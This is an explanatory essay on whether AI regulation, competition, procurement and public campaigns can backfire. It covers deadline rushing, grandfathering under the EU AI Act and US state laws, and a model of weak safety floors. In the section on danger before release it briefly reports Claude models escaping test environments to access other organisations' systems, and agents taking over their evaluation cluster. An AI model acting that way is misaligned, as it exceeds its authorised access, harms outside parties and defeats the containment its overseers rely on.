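# Can regulation and other outside pressure on AI developers raise the risks they target?

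## What would count as pressure raising the risk it targets?

Laws, competitors, government customers and public campaigns put pressure on the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that pressure comes from lawmakers and campaigners who want fewer accidents, less misuse and firmer human control over the systems. Critics of particular measures sometimes argue that those measures will leave the world in more danger than if nobody had acted.

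Many countries might agree to a treaty limiting how capable their AI systems may become. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, expects democracies with open research and the rule of law to keep the treaty, and outsiders could see whether they did. Authoritarian states with closed research programmes would keep it only if they chose to. The treaty would slow the developers that worry people least without constraining the others, producing outcomes "contrary to" its stated aims.

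Koonin, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, may be right about who would comply. But for the treaty to make the world more dangerous, the unconstrained developers would also have to make gains they would not have made without it, and the extra danger from them would have to outweigh whatever safety the slowdown added elsewhere. Nobody can settle this by reasoning about incentives alone, because the answer depends on how large these effects are.

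### Backfire and its look-alikes

An intervention *backfires* when it leaves the targeted risk higher than it would have been without the intervention. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. AI systems keep improving for reasons unrelated to any one rule, so the risk can grow after a rule takes effect even if it would have grown more without the rule. The risk can also fall after a rule that backfired, if other factors lowered it by more than the rule raised it.

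People often say a rule backfires when their complaint is different, such as that the rule does nothing. Koonin thinks formal safety tests required for release are "unlikely to be effective", because the risks are so broad, models can be used in so many ways and the technology changes so quickly. If that is correct, the tests waste effort without changing the risk. To show that they backfire, a critic would also have to show that they raise the risk, for instance because developers take less care once a model has passed.

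Lost revenue and slower innovation are costs that count against a rule, but they are not the risk it was meant to reduce. In June 2026, AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation agenda told Politico that his administration's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The government had just imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of a new OpenAI model, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the executives' complaint was fair, the risk from the models could still have fallen.

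The case hardest to distinguish from pressure that raises its target risk is a rule that lowers that risk but raises another. For example, a rule that delayed AI systems could cut the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack but also delay a cure. Koonin points out that AI already speeds up the search for new drugs and improves diagnosis in radiology and pathology. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The deaths caused by a delay might even be numerous enough to make the rule a mistake, but it would still have lowered the risk it targeted. Judging the rule overall would mean comparing two different harms, whereas the question here is whether one harm went up or down.

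### Merton and Hirschman

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* is the classic treatment of the general problem. Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not foresee. People lack knowledge and may not have time to gather more. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They want the immediate result so badly that they do not look past it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped to spur the labour organisation that then slowed the trend.

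Merton noted that unforeseen results can be welcome, so his category includes lucky surprises, which are not backfire. It also excludes cases of backfire that were foreseen, as when a legislature passes a bill knowing it will make matters worse. Two of Merton's warnings about method apply directly to AI policy. It is hard to know how much an action contributed to what followed, and hard to know what the actor was trying to do, because people revise their account of their purposes afterwards.

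In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied the arguments people have made against reform since the French Revolution, including those against universal suffrage and the welfare state. He sorted them into three types. The *perversity* argument is that a reform will worsen the condition it is supposed to improve. The *futility* argument is that it will have little or no effect. The *jeopardy* argument is that it will endanger an earlier, valuable achievement.

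Backfire is what Hirschman calls perversity, and a rule that does nothing is what he calls futility. His third category, jeopardy, covers much of the worry about lost innovation and lost cures. Hirschman noticed that perversity and futility are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that society reacts strongly to intervention, in the wrong direction, and the second that it hardly reacts at all. A critic can consistently make one argument about one measure and the other about another, as Koonin does with the treaty and the release tests, but a critic who makes both against the same rule has to choose between them.

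Hirschman distrusted perversity arguments because they are convenient. They let a speaker applaud a goal while opposing every means of reaching it, which is useful to companies facing a new rule. He accepted that some reforms backfire, but argued that people claim this far more often than it happens, so the claim needs evidence in each case.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's AI systems create 15 units of risk a year, where a unit is a fixed amount of expected harm (the chance of a harm multiplied by its size). Ten units come from models the company releases to the public. The other five come from *internal deployment*, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it, without release to customers.

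A new rule makes release slower and more expensive. The company releases fewer models and tests them better, so risk from release falls from 10 to 6. It also keeps more of its strongest models in-house and uses them there, so risk from internal deployment rises. The table shows two possible sizes for that increase.

| | Public release | Internal deployment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 10 | 5 | 15 |
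| Rule, smaller shift indoors | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Rule, larger shift indoors | 6 | 10 | 16 |

In the middle row, the rule works, but less well than it seems to, because it removes four units of risk and three come back, for a net reduction of one. In the bottom row, five come back, so the rule backfires. The rule breaks even when internal risk is 9.

An official who monitors only public releases sees the same 40% fall, from 10 to 6, in both versions. More precise data on released models would not help, because the difference between success and backfire is entirely in the column the official is not watching. Evidence that some risky work moved inside companies does not show that the rule backfired, though critics often assume it does. In the middle row, three-quarters of the benefit was lost this way, and the rule was still worth having on safety grounds.

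The example also shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose total risk was 12 in the year before the rule and would have climbed to 15 without it because models were getting stronger. In the middle row the total ends at 14, so risk rose by two units after the rule passed, even though the rule left it one unit lower than it would otherwise have been. Now suppose risk started at 18 and would have fallen to 15 without the rule because defences were improving. In the bottom row the total ends at 16, so risk fell by two units, even though the rule left it one unit higher than it would otherwise have been.

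Whether pressure has raised the risk it targets depends on what the target is. The bottom row is a success with an ugly side effect if lawmakers only wanted safer public products, but a backfire if they wanted less danger from the developer's models overall. Lawmakers have sometimes specified the target. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That definition fully covers harm from a model that was never released.

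### The kinds of pressure, and danger before release

*Law* is the most familiar form of pressure, and the word "backfire" fits it most easily because a statute usually states its purpose.

*Competition* matters because it makes some companies less careful than they would otherwise be, though it has no purpose of its own. Amodei writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute, and describes Anthropic's strategy as an attempt to start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers held to comparable standards.

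*Government purchasing* puts pressure on developers through contracts. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the US Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. A customer that large can ask for changes in how a model behaves, and the companies have reason to listen.

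*Public campaigns* put pressure on companies through public opinion, and on governments, which might then pass laws. For example, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a worldwide ban on developing AI vastly more capable than people.

All four can change what companies release and when, and what they do with a model before release. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, poses some dangers before any customer uses it. Testing is one source of them, because developers give a new model difficult tasks, sometimes with access to real computer systems, to find out what it can do. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents,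 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) discusses a case in which AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation.

Thieves can also steal a model before its release. A trained model is a set of numbers, its *weights*, and whoever copies them has the model. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Persuasion quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's and the military's classified systems in hours. Withholding the model kept that ability from the public, but anyone who copied the weights would still have it.

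### The rules as of December 2026

The *EU AI Act* has the strongest enforcement powers of the current rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must supply technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models face only the last two duties unless they carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave in tests, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) sets out the timetable. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a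 model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary *Code of Practice* published in July 2025. More than twenty have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

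California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, follow and publish a *safety framework*, which states the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

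As amended, New York's *RAISE Act* follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines for a first violation run up to $1 million.

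Illinois went further with *SB 315*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The details below come from the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor's signature. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must

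- publish a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights, as well as release;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments no later than the day they deploy a new model, where "deploy" means making it available to a third party;
- send the state summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
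- hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The engrossed bill also starts the framework duty in 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A developer must file a yearly disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, but it does not need state approval for a particular model.

The main federal instrument is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it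 to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the detailed framework on schedule by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but did not publish it at the time. On 9 September a coalition was still asking the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

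The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* followed on 29 September 2026. The president and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. It also promises to have an internal team check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator check them independently, and a board committee oversee all of this. The Accord covers danger before release more directly than many laws do, with a specific promise that models will not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

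The AI Responsibility Accord has no legal force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories agreed that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that a bill already in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has many of the same elements. The companies therefore have some notice of what a binding federal rule might contain, but no start date has been set.

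## Do developers hurry when they see a rule coming?

Lawmakers usually announce a rule well before it applies, so that companies can prepare. Companies can also spend that time doing what the rule will soon forbid or make expensive. An *anticipation effect* is a change in behaviour caused by a rule that is expected but not yet in force. In AI, the worry is that a developer will rush a model out before a deadline, with less testing than if no rule were coming.

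### The green paradox

The best-known version of this argument comes from climate economics. In *Public policies against global warming*, Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued that governments had considered the users of oil, coal and gas but overlooked the owners. Owners who expect climate policy to tighten also expect their fuel to sell for less in future, so they extract it faster now. The extra supply lowers today's price, buyers burn more, and emissions rise in the years before the policy takes effect. Sinn called this the *green paradox*.

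Suppose the owner of a barrel of oil can make $50 by selling it today or $55 by selling it next year. At 5% interest, today's $50 would grow to $52.50, so it pays to wait. But if the owner expects a new tax to cut next year's profit to $51, it pays to sell now.

The timing matters in Sinn's argument because the owner can sell the barrel only once. The argument does not apply directly to AI developers, who can sell access to the same model today and again next year. A deadline can still give them a reason to hurry if releasing before it brings a lasting advantage. The most obvious one is *grandfathering*, which means exempting products that already exist when a rule takes effect.

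### A release decision

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a model ready to sell. Further testing would save it $40m in expected accident losses, such as lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, but the delay would cost it $30m. If no rule is coming, the company is $10m better off testing first.

Now lawmakers announce a rule that will take effect while the company is still testing. Complying will cost $25m, but systems already on sale are exempt. The table shows what each choice costs the company.

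| | Release now | Test first | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | $40m | $30m | Test first |
| Rule that exempts systems already on sale | $40m | $55m | Release now |
| Rule with no exemption | $65m | $55m | Test first |

Releasing now is $15m cheaper with the exemption. Without it, the company owes the $25m either way, so testing keeps its original $10m advantage. Complying costs the same under both versions of the rule, so the exemption alone causes the early release. In this example, any exemption worth more than $10m to the company would have that effect.

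The early release adds $40m of expected accident losses, but the rule could still reduce losses overall. If it cut expected losses by $15m on each later release, three later releases would more than offset the increase. The overall result would be worse if accidents also hurt people who could never sue the company, because the company leaves those losses out of its decision.

### Forests, guns and nuclear tests

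The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land. If the land would suit the species but no animals have moved in yet, the owner can legally cut down the trees to make sure they don't.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners in North Carolina did this to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker. The bird prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Setting aside enough forest for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Lueck and Michael followed 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990, using the number of colonies nearby to measure how likely each owner was to face restrictions. They controlled for factors including the age, type and value of the trees.

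Owners had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners near many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger, on average, than owners near few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners changed their plans drastically. If a tenth of the owners near many woodpeckers cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not within 5, possibly because some of the closest plots were already restricted and their owners could not cut.

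Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cleared between 5,090 and 15,144 acres to avoid the Act, enough to support 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies in ideal conditions. The state's main population had 371 colonies in 1990, so the loss was substantial. But the Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael had no way to estimate how much forest that saved, so they could not say whether the Act left the bird with more habitat or less.

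Lueck and Michael (2004) found the same pattern of early cutting in data from the 1980s but little sign of it in the 1990s. In 1992 officials roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect. From 1995 they also offered to impose no further restrictions on owners who protected an agreed base population of birds. These changes probably removed much of the reason to cut early.

Landowners have reacted similarly to other conservation rules. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that the prospect of habitat protection brought land development forward by about a year. In 1999, after North Carolina officials proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

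Americans bought more guns in response to a proposed gun control law that never passed. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, President Obama called for tighter gun control. The debate ran until a bill failed in Congress on 17 April 2013. Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and accidental deaths*, estimate from background checks that Americans bought three million extra guns. Accidental gun deaths rose and fell with gun sales, and rose most in the states where sales jumped most. In *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, Levine and McKnight put the additional deaths at around 20 children and 40 adults. HealthDay (2017) gives the increase in accidental gun deaths as 27% overall and 64% among children.

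EconoFact's *Catch-22?* points out that gun sales stayed high for as long as the political debate lasted, which suggests that people were buying partly because they expected new restrictions, and not only because the shooting frightened them. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* (Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín, 2020) found that between 1999 and 2017, news coverage of gun control helped to predict later background checks, while mass shootings themselves did not.

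The comparison between states is less secure because it depends on which states had spikes in sales, and studies disagree about California. Levine and McKnight name it as a state with no spike. *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms* summarises work by Studdert and colleagues, who found that Californians bought 53% more handguns than expected in the six weeks after Sandy Hook. The two studies did, however, measure different things.

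If the estimate of 60 deaths is roughly right, this case is closer to a true backfire than the forest case is. The debate put more guns in people's homes, and because the bill failed, there was no new federal law to save lives later.

Governments can also hurry to act before a restriction begins. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were about to begin talks on ending nuclear tests, and the Americans set themselves a deadline of midnight on 31 October. The three countries carried out 55 tests in 1957, 116 in 1958 and none in 1959, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The number of American tests rose from 32 in 1957 to 77 in 1958, with 29 in October 1958 alone. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the burst partly to weapons laboratories rushing as many devices as possible to the test range before the moratorium,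 and partly to an arms race that was already speeding up.

Opponents of testing wanted to end radioactive fallout, among other harms, and the rush made it worse for a while. Strontium-90 fallout peaked sharply at Fayetteville, Arkansas, in the spring of 1959, and the measurements in *On the Stratospheric Fallout of Strontium-90* suggest that a large part of it came from the tests of autumn 1958.

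Over a longer period, the moratorium probably reduced the number of tests. At the 1957 rate, the three countries would have carried out 110 tests in 1959 and 1960, but they carried out none. That reduction is larger than the increase in 1958, when they ran 61 more tests than in 1957, some of which would have happened anyway. The comparison is rough because it stops before testing resumed in 1961 and counts all tests equally, although a large bomb can produce far more fallout than a small one.

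### Coal and oil

Sinn's own prediction did less well in its first empirical test. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012), later published in the *European Economic Review*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf studied the US Acid Rain Program, which became law in November 1990 and capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants from January 1995. Coal owners had four years' warning that their coal would become harder to sell, especially if it was high in sulphur. By Sinn's reasoning, they should have sold more at once, which would have lowered prices and led power plants to burn more coal, and dirtier coal, until the cap took effect.

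Di Maria and colleagues used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 to compare the older, dirtier plants that the cap would cover first with plants that had less freedom to respond, mostly because earlier pollution rules already bound them. The spot price of coal, which plants pay for immediate delivery, was about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. But the older plants as a group did not increase their coal use relative to the others. From 1991 their spot purchases shifted towards cleaner coal, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Only the older plants that relied heavily on the spot market bought more coal in total.

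Most plants could do little to take advantage of the lower price. They bought most of their coal under contracts averaging about ten years, many already ran near full capacity, and four years was too short to justify expanding. Some states also required plants to submit compliance plans for approval in advance, and plants in those states cut sulphur more than others did.

The program's design probably helped too, because it gave plants no reward for hurrying. A landowner who felled trees early escaped the restriction, but a plant that burned extra coal in 1993 still faced the cap in 1995. A plant also could not earn a larger emissions allowance by burning more coal after the announcement, because regulators based allowances on fuel use in 1985–87.

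*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) gives Sinn more support. It examines the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. When the bill's odds of becoming law rose on a prediction market, the price of oil for future delivery fell. Norman and Schlenker calculate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2–4%. Nobody could observe that increase directly because the bill failed, and in the Acid Rain case prices fell without a general rise in coal use.

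Even if the 2–4% increase is real, it does not show that the bill would have backfired. The economist Reyer Gerlagh distinguishes a *weak* green paradox, in which emissions rise in the short run, from a *strong* one, in which total climate damage rises. Only the strong version counts as a backfire, because a law that brings some oil consumption forward can still reduce total damage if it keeps enough oil in the ground later.

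### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the EU AI Act contains grandfathering rules for AI that was already on the market or in use when the Act's duties began. The table gives the dates in the version adopted in 2024. "High-risk" systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety parts in regulated products.

| Existing AI | On the market or in use before | When it must comply |
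| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Only if their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of large EU databases, such as those for visas and border control | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

None of these exemptions covers the practices the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

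The second row is most like the exemption in the worked example, because it has no end date. A company that sold a hiring system in July 2026 could have kept selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launched the same system a few months later would have had to meet them.

In 2026 the EU then postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the *Digital Omnibus*, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit. It moved from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts.

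The European Commission's proposal for the package also moved the exemption's cut-off to match the new start dates. A company that had rushed out a hiring system to beat August 2026 would have gained nothing, since it could have spent another 16 months testing and still qualified. Companies that expect further postponements have less reason to hurry. But a later cut-off also lets more systems reach the market under the old rules, including many whose makers never hurried.

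An exemption that ends when a design changes can also discourage improvements. From the 1970s, US federal limits on sulphur dioxide applied to new power plants but not old ones. Owners responded by keeping their old boilers running longer, as Di Maria and colleagues note, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. The maker of an exempt hiring system has a similar reason to put off a redesign that would trigger the full requirements, even if it would make the system safer. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting changes made for safety, or by giving every existing system a fixed deadline, as Article 111 already does for systems intended for public authorities.

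### Have AI developers hurried?

There is no public evidence that any AI developer brought a release forward to beat a legal date.

The EU gave general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 a two-year exemption, which was developers' best opportunity so far to benefit from hurrying. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of that year, on 7 August. Releasing it a week earlier would have qualified it for the exemption, so either the exemption was not worth hurrying for or OpenAI could not have been ready in time. If the deadline sped up the release at all, it did not do so by enough for GPT-5 to qualify.

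One release cannot show whether developers hurry to beat deadlines, and the lack of other evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a company that cut its testing short would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Developers also release models so often that some will come out just before any given date by chance. Levine and McKnight could compare gun sales across dozens of states, but only a handful of companies build frontier models and few legal deadlines have passed, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Stronger evidence would be internal documents that mention the deadline, or a test plan that a company shortened as the date approached.

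One better reason to doubt that developers have hurried much is that they tend to replace general-purpose models every few months, and an exemption for one model does not extend to the next. Suppose the company in the worked example plans to launch a replacement six months after the rule takes effect. If the $25m pays for things the whole company needs, such as better security and a team to assess risks, the company will have to spend the full amount when it launches the replacement, so releasing the first model early only postpones the payment by six months. At 10% interest a year, postponing the payment is worth about $1.2m, far less than the $10m the company gains by testing first.

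Some costs apply to a single model, such as evaluating it and documenting its training data. Releasing the model early would avoid them altogether. In the example, hurrying would pay only if these costs made up more than about $9m of the $25m.

The two-year limit on the EU exemption makes little difference to this calculation. If a developer retires a model after a year, two years of grace are as good as a permanent exemption. Either is worth little, because the developer will soon want to sell a new model. The calculation is quite different for a hiring system that stays on sale for ten years with few changes, so an anticipation effect is more likely among makers of specialised high-risk products than among companies that build frontier models.

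The EU's one-year wait before enforcement further reduced the pressure to hurry, because even a model that missed the exemption faced no fines at first. In the United States, the new state laws place many duties on the company rather than on the model, so a developer that releases a model in December 2026 will still have to publish a safety framework under New York's law in January.

Developers would have more reason to hurry if a future law limited how much computing power they could use to train a model. A company that finished a large training run before the limit applied would keep the model and what it had learned from building it, much as the weapons laboratories kept the results of their 1958 tests. A long notice period would give companies time to start such runs, and an exemption for existing models would let them profit from the models they trained. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive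 by applying the limit to the use of models trained after the law was announced, even if the law took effect later.

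## Can a weak safety rule be worse than none?

A rule can change the behaviour of companies it does not cover. Many AI products pass through two companies, and both affect how safe the product is. For example, a firm selling software that summarises doctors' notes would probably buy a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and adapt it for clinics. If only the software firm has to meet a *safety floor*, a legal minimum level of safety for a product or firm, the developer may do less to make its model safe.

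Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, worked out when a weak safety rule would leave a product less safe than no rule at all. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026. Laufer uses restaurants as a comparison in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers could relax their own checks because they would know the restaurants were checking.

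### Two companies and a floor

The simplest version of the model has one developer, one specialist that adapts the developer's AI, and a regulator. They act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer builds the technology to a safety level β₀.
3. The specialist raises the safety level to β₁ and sells the product.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

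Safety is a single number that starts at zero. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r times β₁. The developer receives a share δ of it and the specialist receives the rest. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, so every further bit costs more than the one before. Their payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing. The developer chooses first and can predict how the specialist will respond, so solving the model means starting with the specialist's choice and working backwards.

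If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then with no rule the specialist earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Adding x units costs x², so its cost rises at a rate of 2x. It stops when 2x reaches 0.5, so it adds 0.25 units however much the developer has supplied. The developer faces the same calculation and also supplies 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

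Next, the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below the 0.50 the product already reaches. The developer can now supply nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. Adding 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings it 0.245 in revenue. The specialist complies because the remaining 0.0049 is better than walking away with nothing. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875 before the floor. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

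The developer could not have done this without the rule. If it had supplied nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's payoff would have dropped to 0.125.

A floor of 0.49 lowers safety by only 2%, but one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. If the developer supplies nothing, its payoff is half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. The specialist's payoff is then half the floor, minus the floor squared, which stays positive until the floor reaches 0.50. So any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while floors below 0.375 change nothing.

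A floor above 0.50 raises safety even though the developer still cuts back. With a floor of 0.60, for example, the developer supplies about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist in business.

The harmful band is narrower when the developer gets less of the revenue, running only from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer gets a fifth. The problem remains when the companies negotiate their shares. When Laufer and colleagues had them negotiate knowing about the 0.49 floor, the developer took about 88% of the revenue and supplied 0.245, and final safety was again 0.49.

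### Floors on both companies

Suppose instead that the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. The developer supplies 0.5 and the specialist adds another 0.5, at a cost of 0.25 each. Revenue is 1, so each company receives 0.5 and keeps 0.25 after costs. Safety has doubled, and both companies earn more than they did without a rule.

| Floor | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
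| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies prefer this result, but they need a law to reach it because the specialist would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement. Suppose each promised to add 0.5. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. If the specialist broke its promise, the developer would be left with 0.125, less than it gets without any deal. Expecting this, the developer would not add its 0.5 in the first place. The floors act as a *commitment device*, which makes a promise believable by removing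 the option to break it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why some companies call for regulation.

A strict floor on the specialist alone also brings safety up to 1, but the developer takes all the profit. A floor on the developer alone raises safety at the developer's expense. In this example, a lawmaker who cares only about safety could choose either, as long as the floor is high enough. The choice between them matters most when the floor is low, because in the model a floor on the developer alone never lowers safety.

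### How far the result reaches

Laufer and colleagues proved that the 0.49 case generalizes. Whenever costs are quadratic, as above, and each company gets some of the revenue, some floor on the specialist will make the product less safe. In the model, a floor can have this effect only if it is below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway.

A second version lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor still backfires as long as both companies would have invested in both qualities without a rule. This condition fails if safety makes performance much more expensive. If a units of performance and b units of safety cost a² + b² + 2kab, and customers value the two equally, the theorem holds when k is below 1. They also solved 49,686 versions of this game on a computer and found floors that backfired under each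 of three standard ways of bargaining over revenue.

Here, a "weak" rule is one that sets a floor no higher than what companies already do. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, uses the word for light-touch laws that are easier to pass than an international ban on superintelligent AI. A law can be weak in Dickens's sense and still require more than companies currently do, and the theorem is no argument against such a law.

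The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies would supply none, and a floor could not lower it. The theorem is therefore less worrying for the largest dangers, because customers have less reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on strangers than for medical software that gets the patient's dose right. Companies probably supply too little of that protection against cyberattacks, so even a modest floor may exceed what they do now. The payoffs leave out harm to outsiders, so "both better off" refers only to the two companies.

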